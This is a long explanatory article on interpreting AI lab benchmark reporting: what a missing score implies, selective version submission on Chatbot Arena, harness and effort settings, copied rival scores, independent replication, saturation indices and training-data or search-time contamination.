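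These experiments were simplified games, and a company choosing a model for thousands of employees has more reason to be careful than a participant did. But people reading a launch announcement rarely get the kind of feedback that made receivers in the games more sceptical. A lab that withholds weak scores can therefore expect to benefit, at least with the general public.

Labs do publish some bad results anyway, as do company managers. Smith cites an estimate that voluntary disclosure theory can't explain how often managers do this. They may want a reputation for candour or fear being sued. A realistic estimate of a missing score should therefore allow for a lab that usually withholds weak scores but sometimes publishes them.

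### Putting numbers on an omission

A reader can combine these considerations with Bayes' rule. Suppose that before seeing the launch table, the reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is weak on a certain benchmark, meaning that it would score poorly if tested. The reader also thinks that the lab runs the test 80% of the time and, when it does, publishes 90% of strong results and 20% of weak ones.

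If the model is weak, the score is missing 84% of the time, either because the lab didn't run the test (20%) or because it ran the test and withheld the result (80% × 80% = 64%). If the model is strong, the score is missing 28% of the time (20% + 80% × 10%). So an omission is three times as likely for a weak model as for a strong one. If the odds were even to begin with, a missing score raises the chance that the model is weak to 84/(84 + 28), or 75%.

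If the lab runs the test only 20% of the time, the score is missing for 96% of weak models and 82% of strong ones, so a missing score raises the chance that the model is weak to only 54%. The table adds two more cases and separately covers whether the lab had a weak result and withheld it, which readers often confuse with whether the model is weak.

| Chance that the lab ran the test | Chance that the model is weak, given the omission | Chance that the lab withheld a weak result |
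|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89% | 89% |
| 80% | 75% | 57% |
| 20% | 54% | 9% |
| 5% | 51% | 2% |

In the 80% case, the model is probably weak, but it is only slightly more likely than not that the lab concealed a weak result, because there is a 36% chance that it never ran the test and a 7% chance that it left out a strong result. The middle column matters most to someone choosing a model, while an accusation of selective reporting depends on the right column.

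In general, if r is the chance that the lab runs the test, s the share of strong results it publishes and w the share of weak ones, then an omission multiplies the odds of weakness by (1 − rw)/(1 − rs). When r and s are both 1, the denominator is zero and an omission proves weakness, which is the unravelling result again. Dye's exception corresponds to an r below 1. The multiplier is then at most 1/(1 − r), which it reaches when the lab publishes every strong score and hides every weak one. With r at 20%, that maximum is 1.25, so if the odds start even, an omission can raise the chance of weakness to no more than 56%.

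If every lab has stopped reporting a test, either r is close to zero or s and w are both tiny. Either way, the multiplier is close to 1, so the reader learns almost nothing from the omission.

The starting estimate also matters. If the lab's models usually do well on such tests, the reader might start with only a 20% chance that the model is weak. The same threefold multiplier raises that to 43%, so the model is still more likely to be strong than weak.

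The calculation assumes that the lab decides whether to run a test without any idea of the result. Engineers often have a fair idea, and in that case not having run a test is itself mildly suspicious. If they run the test for 90% of strong models but only 70% of weak ones, an omission raises the chance that the model is weak from 50% to 82%, rather than to 75%.

Several omissions together are also weaker evidence than they look. Suppose two missing scores are for tests of the same skill. If we start with even odds that the model is weak at that skill and triple them for each omission, we get a 90% chance that it is weak, but only if the two omissions had separate causes. If the lab simply cut the table to ten rows, or if both tests require image processing and the model can't do it, the second omission adds little evidence to the first.

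### Which omissions to take seriously

Nobody outside a lab knows its values of r, s and w, and the figures above are only illustrations. But readers can check some facts that should raise or lower their estimates of these values.

A missing score is most informative when the lab reported that test for its previous model. The lab already has the code to run the test, so it probably ran it again, and readers would expect to see the new score compared with the old one. The omission is less informative if the lab has moved to a newer version of the test or dropped the test for all its models, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified.

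A missing score is also more significant if rivals still report the test, because the test is then less likely to be saturated or discredited, and a strong score would be useful in marketing. According to the unofficial tracker AI Stats, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reported scores on Humanity's Last Exam between February and June 2026. If another frontier lab had left it out of a June launch, readers would have had reason to ask why. By October, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* listed the full exam as a legacy test, and the evaluator was using a 1,000-question subset instead. The same list included AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond, LiveCodeBench and MMLU-Pro, the four most popular benchmarks of 2025 in Baack and colleagues' ranking. Labs can still report a test after an evaluator retires it, but if they don't, an innocent reason is more likely than it was before.

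A missing score is harder to excuse on a quick test than on a long one. A lab can put a few hundred multiple-choice questions to a model in an afternoon, while the 170 runs of FrontierSWE v2 can take about 3,400 hours of model time.

These conditions reinforce one another. For a cheap test that the lab reported last time and rivals still report, the chance that the lab ran it (r) and the chance that it would publish a strong result (s) might both be 95%. If the lab publishes 20% of weak results, an omission raises the probability that the model does poorly on the test from 50% to 89%. For an expensive test that no other lab has taken up, r might be 10% and s 60%, in which case an omission raises the probability only to 51%.

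Many results missing from a launch table are in the system card, so a reader should check there first. The lab's own habits are also a better baseline than the industry's. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Depth of documentation had almost no relation to a model's popularity (R² below 0.01), but it varied systematically between developers. They counted safety and governance terms, not benchmark scores, so the parallel is loose. Still, if a lab always publishes little, one more missing score is weak evidence about its latest model.

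### When outsiders run the test

Readers don't have to guess about a missing score if someone else has measured it. Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* lists evaluations of Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon dated 28 and 30 September 2026. The company runs all the tests itself, so both models have scores on the same index (67.0% and 68.9%) regardless of what their makers published. A lab that expects independent testing gains less by hiding a weak score, because the advantage may last only through the launch coverage.

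Outsiders can't always produce a missing score themselves. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, nobody could independently evaluate Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it publicly. Fable 5 was available, but its safeguards switched to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, on about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis' index, so the resulting score partly reflected Opus's performance.

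An unfavourable outside result also does not prove that the lab withheld one, because the test may not have existed when the model was launched. Pearl (2026), in *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated*, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came fourth on Artificial Analysis' index at its debut in October 2026 but lost that place the following week, when the index was updated. Moonshot could not have reported a score on the new edition at launch. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, found GPT-6.2 Astra the best model overall on their 206 professional tasks but poor at software engineering. They had released the benchmark only that month, so its absence from OpenAI's launch table is no evidence of concealment.

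Outside tests can also turn up unexpectedly good results. Willison quotes Artificial Analysis's 2025 finding that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, scored 93% on a test of customer service work, the highest score the evaluator had measured. A reader who had taken a missing score on that test as a sign of weakness would have been wrong.

In 2026, Anthropic left three coding tests out of its summary table for Fable 5.1, although it reported the scores in the body of the system card. The model came first on two of them, so a reader who assumed it had done badly on all three would have been right about only one. Milgrom's prediction for crowded tables also fails here, because the table kept a medical test on which the model's score had fallen slightly.

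## Checking how a reported score was produced

After picking a benchmark, a lab still decides which version of the model to test, how many attempts to allow, which harness and effort setting to use, whether to run all the tasks, and which rivals to include in the launch table. These choices can change a score by several points, and some by dozens, without anyone reporting a false number.

### Picking the best of many versions

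The best-documented case comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from anonymous AI models. The site uses the Bradley-Terry model to turn these votes into ratings. The gap between two AI models' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined data from Chatbot Arena on about 2 million votes, 243 models and 42 providers, from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that the site let a few providers test several unreleased versions of a model at once, under aliases, and publish only the one they preferred. They traced 27 such versions to Meta in March 2025, just before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 to Google from January to March. They also found 16 more from Meta on a separate leaderboard for images. They found none from academic labs. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere,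 a smaller AI company with its own models on the site, and the study began because they suspected the site was showing those models too rarely. They disclosed this, and readers can check the main argument without trusting them.

The argument is the same as for a lab that publishes the best of ten test scores, except that the noise here comes from the limited number of votes. Suppose a lab submits 27 equally good versions and the noise follows a normal distribution. Each version has a 97.7% chance of scoring less than two standard deviations above its true level, so the chance that all 27 do is 0.977²⁷, or a little over half. On average, the highest of the 27 scores is 2.0 standard deviations above the true level. The best of ten is already about 1.5 above, so the first ten versions account for most of the gain.

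To convert that to rating points, we need the size of the noise. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model, Cohere's Aya Vision 8B, twice under different names. It received ratings of 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 21 points, and four other models ranked between the two copies. If those margins are the usual 95% intervals, the standard deviation of the noise was about 11 points. Two copies of one model would then differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time, so this gap is not unusual. With the same amount of noise, a lab that submitted 27 identical models and published the best score would gain about 22 points on average from noise alone.

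Real versions differ in strength, however, so part of the gain is genuine. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, which received ratings of 1059 and 1097, a gap that noise alone would rarely produce. If the versions' true strengths vary with standard deviation τ and the noise has standard deviation σ, the best of 27 scores about 2√(τ² + σ²) above the average version, and the genuine share of that lead is τ²/(τ² + σ²). If both standard deviations are 11 points, the best version leads by about 31 points, and half of that lead is genuine. Every lab has to choose among candidate versions before a launch, and nobody would object to a lab choosing a better one and releasing it.

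This caveat weakens the paper's simulations. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of versions with an average rating of 1200 to estimate the gain from testing more of them. In one passage they put the gain at about 50 points for 20 versions, and in another at about 100 points for 10 versions. The first figure implies that the measured ratings had a standard deviation of about 27 points, and the second about 65. Both are far above the 11 points of noise in the Aya test, so if that noise is typical, most of the simulated gain came from versions that voters really preferred. In a further simulation, a weaker family of models overtakes a stronger one that made a single submission. There, too, the published version may deserve its place, but its rank wouldn't show that the lab's other models are as good.

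Private testing also gives providers data, because a provider that serves its own model to the site sees every prompt visitors send to that model. Singh and colleagues collected 5.9% of the prompts with one version in the Arena and 19.4% with three. They estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%.

The paper's figure of a 112% improvement measures the effect of training on Arena data, not of choosing the best version. The researchers trained a model three times on the same amount of data, with 0%, 30% and then 70% of it coming from the Arena. On ArenaHard, a fixed test set that closely tracks the site's rankings, the model's win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, an increase of 26.4 percentage points, or 112% of the starting value. The Arena data helped little on other tasks, which suggests that the model had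 mostly learned what Arena voters like.

Singh and colleagues proposed five changes to the rules:

- Publish every score permanently, including those of private versions.
- Limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time, and announce the limit.
- Remove closed, open-weight and open-source models at equal rates.
- Show models to voters according to how uncertain their ratings are.
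- List every removed model. The researchers counted 205 that had quietly stopped appearing, against 47 on the official list.

The site's operators disputed the analysis, replying that a provider is not treated unfairly just because another chooses to submit more models, and that it makes no sense to publish scores for unreleased models that nobody else can test. The first reply would be stronger if every provider had known about the option. The second is reasonable, but the operators could publish the number of versions tested without publishing their scores. Readers need that number to correct for luck. The operators could also discard the private votes and rate the released model on new ones, which would remove only the part of the gain that came from luck.

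Meta's headline Arena rating belonged to an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, adjusted for conversation, and not to the model that people could download. Arena's operators said that Meta should have made this clearer, and they changed their policies. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes a later interview in which Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

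If LeCun is right, luck does not fully explain the effect. Suppose one version of a model scores 70% on coding and 60% on conversation, and another scores 60% and 70%. A lab that tests each version on its better subject can report 70% on both. Both scores are accurate, but no user can get a model that achieves both. LeCun had left the company by the time he made the remark and did not say which scores were affected, so it is good evidence that the practice occurred but of little use for judging how much it mattered. Readers can at least check whether every row of a launch table lists the same exact model name and version, and whether the product on sale matches.

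### Harness and effort setting

The harness can determine the result even when the model version is fixed. The clearest figures come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The test scores models by how few actions they need compared with people. ARC Prize runs it itself with two harnesses. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other, called the provider adapter, uses features that the model's developer designed. For OpenAI's models, it keeps the hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarizes the history when that gets too long.

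| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |

The figures for GPT-6 Astra are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. For the two newer models, the higher scores are from ARC Prize's *Results*, and the standard ones are from Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). *Results* does not name the harness beside each score, but 97.7% for Fable 5.2 can hardly come from the standard one. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by almost 9 points on the standard harness but trails it by about 2 with the adapters, so each lab could truthfully announce that its model was ahead.

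OpenAI has a good case that the adapter is not a trick and that the standard score is not necessarily the more honest one. Its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8% in July 2026. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of the failure to the harness. The software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products, one to keep the reasoning and one to summarize old material. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

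François Chollet, who created the benchmark, largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he said that general settings any customer can switch on are allowed, but harnesses built for the benchmark are not. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when providers use different settings, but considered it acceptable if they clearly report the settings and the cost.

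The right harness therefore depends on the reader's question. The adapter score is more useful to a business that will use a model through its developer's own software, with those settings on. Someone comparing the underlying models needs a common interface, though even that can suit one model better than another. The two kinds of score can't be usefully compared with each other. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that the press, including TNW, widely compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The comparable score for Astra was 62.7%, still an eightfold improvement in two months.

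OpenAI's July result led to a similar mistake about which tasks were tested. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, at 38.3%, beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, at 30.2%. But Sol's score came from the public games, while ARC Prize uses a separate, semi-private set for its verified leaderboard. With the same standard harness for both sets, Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. The public set was evidently easier for Sol, which may explain part of its apparent lead over Opus 5.

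The effort setting, which controls how long a model reasons before acting, also matters. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum. With the adapter, effort made little difference, and scores across the six settings ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%. OpenAI's launch post used the 99.9%, which came from the third-highest setting. TNW reports that a draft sent to journalists had 98.6%, the score at maximum effort. ARC Prize runs each setting only once, so the published figure is the best of six single runs, and a small part of it is probably luck of the kind described above. This matters little here because all six scores are close to the ceiling. On a benchmark where models score around 50%, reporting the best of six runs could reverse a close ranking.

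The effort setting also affects how expensive a rival's model looks. Mowshowitz points out that the first chart in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6.2 shows Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting, where it costs far more than OpenAI's models. Fable 5.2 comes first on Artificial Analysis' index only at that setting, and one level down it ties with its rivals at 62. A lab that wants its own model to look cheaper will prefer to plot the rival at maximum effort. The rival's maker will prefer to quote the maximum score without the cost, so a fair comparison needs both figures from the same run.

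### Where the rivals' scores come from

A launch table usually combines results from different experiments, though readers naturally assume that one lab tested all the models side by side. In the first days of September 2026, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models and reported scores on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark. The scores were 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 74.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 73.7% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 67.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Judged by these scores alone, Meta had the best coding model of the four and Anthropic the worst.

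Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, explains why the labs' reported scores shouldn't be used to rank their models. The labs tested the models under different conditions, which they only partly disclosed. The top and bottom scores were 8 points apart, and changing the harness alone can make a bigger difference. The researchers behind SWE-agent, an early coding harness, raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 points through such changes.

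Marie also traced where the labs got their rivals' numbers. Google's and Meta's methodology notes say that they took competitors' DeepSWE scores from a public leaderboard, and Google copied one score for Claude Opus 5 directly from Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI's table contains a run of four scores on another test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, identical to the run in Anthropic's table. When labs do not copy from each other, the same model can end up with very different scores:

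| Benchmark | Model | Score in Anthropic's table | Score in Meta's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 (computer use) | Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% | 68.3% |
| AutomationBench (business tasks) | Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| AutomationBench (business tasks) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 46.7% |

On AutomationBench, Meta's figures are about twice Anthropic's for both models, probably because the labs used different editions, tools or scoring rules. Meta cannot have been trying to make its rivals look bad, since its table gives them much higher scores. Both tables put Opus 5 ahead, but by 7.3 points in one and 3.6 in the other. Comparing a score from Anthropic's table with one from Meta's would be meaningless.

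Copying a rival's published score is often fairer than rerunning its model. A lab that reruns the model may set it up badly, by accident or otherwise, while the published score shows the model as its maker thinks best. Marie objects to the imbalance when a lab tunes the harness for its own new model, runs it at the highest effort, and compares the result with a rival's older score from a weaker setup. A reader can look for this in the methodology notes. A reader without technical knowledge can also quickly look up one rival model in two or three labs' tables. If its score differs by more than a few points, the rows are not comparable.

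The scores a lab lists for rival models can also change after publication. According to TNW, a Fortune reporter compared archived copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra post and found five altered figures. Claude Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, fell from 87.8% to 78% and then settled at 83%. Astra's own hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Some edits favoured Anthropic. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points, which is true but doesn't explain a drop of nearly ten. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, a company that supplies training data, said that models, harnesses and grading are often still changing in the last hours before a launch. That explains edits in both directions better than a plan to mislead would. It also means that the launch-day figures, which most of the press coverage repeats, are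 the least reliable.

### When outsiders repeat the test

The most direct check on labs' own scores supported them. The research organisation Epoch AI took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared the published scores on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science exam, with scores from its own runs.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
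| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

Epoch AI tested each difference between a lab's score and its own against the standard error of its own score, which was 2 to 3.2 points, and found none statistically significant. That test can miss fairly large differences, because most of a standard error that size on a 198-question exam comes from the choice of questions, and the labs and Epoch AI used the same ones. A lab could have inflated its score by 4 points or more and still passed. Mistral's published score came from an outside evaluator that the company had endorsed. For the other seven models, the labs' scores were 1.1 points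 higher on average, and six of the seven were higher. This small difference could be chance, or the labs may have chosen slightly better settings.

The check makes it unlikely that the major labs invent scores or heavily inflate them on an exam like GPQA Diamond. It includes Llama 4 Maverick, from the family whose Arena result caused the controversy, and that model's gap is the largest positive one but still under 3 points. But GPQA Diamond consists of multiple-choice questions that anyone can put to a model in one step, so the harness has little effect on the score. On ARC-AGI-3, the harness changed a single model's score by 37 points. Agent tests have since become the main results in launch tables, and good results on GPQA Diamond are weak evidence that scores on those tests are reliable. The check also covers only one model per lab, and it can't detect a lab that reports accurate scores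 but leaves out the unflattering ones.

### When outsiders cannot repeat the test

Repeating a test requires normal access to the model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, outside testers often couldn't tell whether they were measuring it or the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 took over when a filter flagged a prompt on cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or AI engineering. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's own apps recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer. Developers who connected to the model directly got a refusal instead and could choose whether to retry with Opus 4.8.

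Vals AI scored Fable 5 in two ways, once with Opus 4.8 answering the questions Fable 5 refused and once with refusals counted as failures. The effect depended on the subject. Counting refusals as failures barely changed the overall index, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but it lowered the GPQA Diamond score from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable 5's rank from second to 94th. The 37.6-point gap consists of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then got right, so Opus 4.8 supplied about 40% of the correct answers behind the higher score.

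A tester could also leave out the refused tasks, but the remaining tasks may be easier or harder than average. Agents' Last Exam, a set of long professional tasks, accounted for this by comparing all models on the tasks that Fable 5 had completed alone. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of them, against 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. On the full set, with Opus 4.8 stepping in, Fable 5 passed 22.0% and GPT-5.5 passed 24.0%. Fable 5 scored slightly below GPT-5.5 by both methods, which gives a reader more reason to trust that ranking.

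Because the filters stayed in place, evaluators resolved the problem by labelling their scores. Artificial Analysis (2026), which had tested Fable 5 before launch in cooperation with Anthropic, stated beside its score of 64.9 that Opus 4.8 had served as the fallback. Vals AI was still publishing two sets of results for Fable 5.1 in September. The blended score is more useful to customers who will keep the fallback on, and the stricter score is more useful to those who work in a filtered field and need Fable itself. Neither score measures what the model could do without its filters, and either can change if Anthropic adjusts them.

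ARC Prize refused to test Fable 5 because Anthropic required all users to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days. Under ARC Prize's testing policy, providers must keep nothing. ARC Prize said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions.

At least part of that dispute was later settled. ARC Prize now lists Fable 5 with 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, the two older versions of its test. ARC Prize's policy still requires zero data retention, so Anthropic presumably agreed to an exception. Willison noted in September that Fable 5 had no published score on ARC-AGI-3, just as OpenAI was advertising 99.9%. The ARC-AGI-3 entries for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 are still blank, and the first Fable model with a score was Fable 5.2, released in November. Other gaps in the list have more ordinary causes. ARC Prize tested Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3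 at only one effort setting because the testing window was short, according to its *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

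## Finding out why a benchmark was dropped

A lab may have a good reason to stop reporting a benchmark that is unrelated to its own score. The best models may score too close together to tell apart, the answers may have leaked, or the tasks may be faulty. Outsiders can check each of these reasons, at least roughly, and they should, because a lab that wants to hide a weak result can often point to a real fault in the test. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text-only benchmarks and found documented quality problems, such as leaked questions or wrong answers, in 40 of them.

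### Saturation

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that models seem able to reach. They measure this with an index between 0 and 1, which they calculate from the best and fifth-best scores on a public leaderboard (s₁ and s₅) and the number of tasks (n).

They start with the standard error of each score, √(s(1 − s)/n^α). If α is 1, this is the usual formula for sampling error. They set α to 0.5, which treats a benchmark with 10,000 tasks as if it had only 100. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen tasks to several hundred thousand, and the largest ones would hardly ever count as saturated under the usual formula because their errors would be so small.

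The next step is to divide the gap between the two scores by the standard error of that gap:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √(SE₁² + SE₅²)

The saturation index is exp(−R²). It equals 1 when the first and fifth models tie and approaches 0 as the gap between them grows relative to the noise. An index of 0.9 or more counts as "very high" saturation, 0.7 to 0.9 as "high", 0.3 to 0.7 as "moderate", 0.01 to 0.3 as "low", and below 0.01 as "very low".

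Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks, the best model scores 80.9% and the fifth-best scores 75%. With α at 0.5, the 500 tasks count as about 22, the standard error of the gap is 12.4 points, and R is 0.48. The index is then 0.80, or "high". With α at 1, the same scores give a standard error of 2.6 points, an R of 2.26 and an index of 0.006, or "very low". In general, changing α from 0.5 to 1 raises the index to the power √n, so on a test with many tasks the index stays high only if it was already very close to 1.

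The usual formula is the better starting point for deciding whether the first model really beats the fifth. A gap of 5.9 points on 500 tasks is more than two standard errors, and the evidence is probably a little stronger than that because both models attempted the same tasks. But leaderboard scores often come from different harnesses, and a longer test doesn't reduce the variation this causes, so it's reasonable to allow for some extra error. Taking the square root of the number of tasks is a convenient way to do that, but it doesn't estimate how much the harnesses differ.

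The table shows the index at both settings for five benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues use as examples. The values for α = 0.5 are theirs, and the values for α = 1 are calculated from their figures.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Gap between first and fifth (points) | Index, α = 0.5 | Index, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 (very high) | 0.70 (high) |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 (very high) | 0.14 (low) |
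| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 (high) | under 0.001 (very low) |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 (moderate) | under 0.001 (very low) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 (low) | under 0.001 (very low) |

Setting α to 1 does not fix the index. MATH-500's saturation comes out as "low" even though its top five models all score between 98.2% and 99.2%, too close for anyone to sensibly use the benchmark to choose between them. The problem is that the index counts as low anywhere below 0.3. That cutoff corresponds to a gap of about 1.1 standard errors, while the conventional threshold for a real difference is about two.

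Akhtar and colleagues tested how sensitive their results are to these choices. Changing α from 0.5 to 1 hardly changed the order of the benchmarks (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of them (11 of 60) stayed in the same band. When the first model was compared with the third instead of the fifth, 48.3% stayed in the same band. They add that most moves were to a neighbouring band, although three of the five examples above move further. The index is therefore good for judging which of two benchmarks is more saturated, but poor for declaring either one finished. A reader can assess a lab's claim that a test is saturated by looking for the gap and the number of tasks.

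With the default setting, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. The best predictors of saturation were a benchmark's age and its number of tasks. Larger tests were less saturated, but the formula partly guarantees this, because more tasks mean a smaller standard error and so a lower index for the same gap. Of the benchmarks released in the past two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. That difference was not statistically significant by itself, though age did stand out in a regression that included the other properties.

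The study also found no sign that private test sets prevent saturation, but only four of its 60 benchmarks were private. About 52% of the sample was unsaturated, so if privacy made no difference, there would still be a 7% chance (0.52⁴) that all four private tests were unsaturated. Even that result, the best possible for privacy, would have missed the conventional 5% threshold for significance. Saturation is also the wrong measure of whether a private test set works, because the purpose of privacy is to stop models from training on the answers. A private test will still saturate if models learn to do the tasks.

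Labs do not seem to drop tests promptly once they saturate. How often a benchmark appeared in developers' technical reports had almost no relation to its saturation (a correlation of 0.05 after allowing for age). This is weak evidence, because the reports cover nearly four years and many were published before a given test saturated. The summary table in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, offers more direct evidence. It includes the telecom part of τ²-bench, a customer support test on which all five models scored between 98.0% and 99.3%.

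When a lab gives saturation as its reason for dropping a benchmark, two further checks help. The first is whether the lab's own model has reached the plateau. If the top five models are level at 95% but the lab's model scores 85%, the test still shows that the model is behind, so saturation doesn't justify dropping it. The second is how high the plateau is, because a lab that drops a test on which scores have stalled with room left to improve may be leaving behind a problem that nobody has solved. The top models on LiveBench, for example, are bunched at about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, but their index can't distinguish it from saturation because it treats the highest score so far as the ceiling.

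### Answers in the training data

Leaked answers can help a model through contamination or answer exposure. In contamination, the tasks or answers were in the model's training data, so it may have memorized them. In answer exposure, the model finds the answers during the test. The difference matters when judging a lab's reasons for dropping a benchmark, because a lab can often fix answer exposure by blocking the source and running the task again. It can't easily remove memorized answers from a model, so contamination may make a task permanently unusable.

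Contamination probably happens most often when labs collect training text from the web, where people post benchmark questions and discuss the answers. Anthropic acknowledges in the Opus 4.6 card that answers can get into the training data by accident, and that removing them "is not an exact science". Filters that look for a benchmark's exact wording will miss translated or reworded questions. Labs also train models on text written by other models, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5.1, and a model that has memorized a test question could reproduce it in that text in different words.

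A lab may also train on public benchmark tasks deliberately. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic first stated that it had trained the model only on the public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1, an early puzzle test from ARC Prize. It corrected this in November 2025 to say that it had used a reshuffled mixture of the public training and public test tasks. It also replaced a chart of scores on the public test tasks with scores on a semi-private set that the model had not trained on. The public scores were a poor measure of how the model would handle new puzzles, but the semi-private set still gave a usable result.

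Testers have four main ways to look for contamination:

- **Canary strings.** A benchmark's makers put a unique random code in its files. Developers can then filter out any document that contains the code, and testers can ask a model to complete it. A model that succeeds has almost certainly trained on a document containing the code. Failure proves little, since many copies of the questions circulate without it.
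- **Recall probes.** A tester removes part of a question, such as one of the wrong options, and asks the model to supply it. Wrong options are fairly arbitrary, so a model that reproduces them exactly has probably seen them. Akhtar and colleagues cite work by Deng and colleagues (2024), in which GPT-4 and Claude restored the deleted pieces of genuine benchmark questions suspiciously often. A probe of this kind can miss a model that trained on reworded questions.
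- **Fresh tasks.** A tester compares scores on the public tasks with scores on new or private ones of the same kind. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, did better on the public games of ARC-AGI-3 than on the semi-private ones. Such a gap may mean that the public tasks leaked or simply that they are easier.
- **Date splits.** A tester compares tasks published before the model's training data ends with tasks published afterwards.

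Dates alone can raise suspicion of contamination before anyone runs a test. Anthropic trained Opus 4.6 on web data up to May 2025, and students took the AIME 2025 mathematics exam that February, so all of its questions were public in time to be collected. The model scored 99.79%, and Anthropic warns in the model's card that contamination may have inflated the result. Anthropic kept the score in the body of the card but left it out of the summary table, which seems a fair way to treat a doubtful result.

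To measure the effect of leaked questions, a tester also needs to allow for difficulty. Suppose a model solves 80% of 100 older problems and 65% of 100 newer ones. The 15-point gap is about 2.4 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the newer problems may be harder. An older model whose training ended before either set appeared can serve as a control. If it also does 15 points worse on the newer problems, difficulty explains the gap. If it does only 3 points worse, the other 12 points are probably due to leaked questions, or to something else the first model learned about the period when the older problems appeared.

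Date splits are hard to use on launch day. Fable 5.1's training data runs to June 2026 and the model came out on 1 September, so only tasks published in July and August were both available at launch and clearly too late for training. Few benchmarks add enough tasks in two months for a useful comparison.

### Answers found during the test

A model with web access may come across the benchmark it is being tested on while searching. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, measured how often this happens, mainly with Tongyi Deep Research, an agent from Alibaba, where some of the researchers work. They ran it on six sets of medical questions and recorded three kinds of leak. In the mildest, a search returned a link to a site that hosts or copies benchmarks. In the second, the agent opened a page with the question's text or context but no answer.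 In the most serious, the page had both question and answer.

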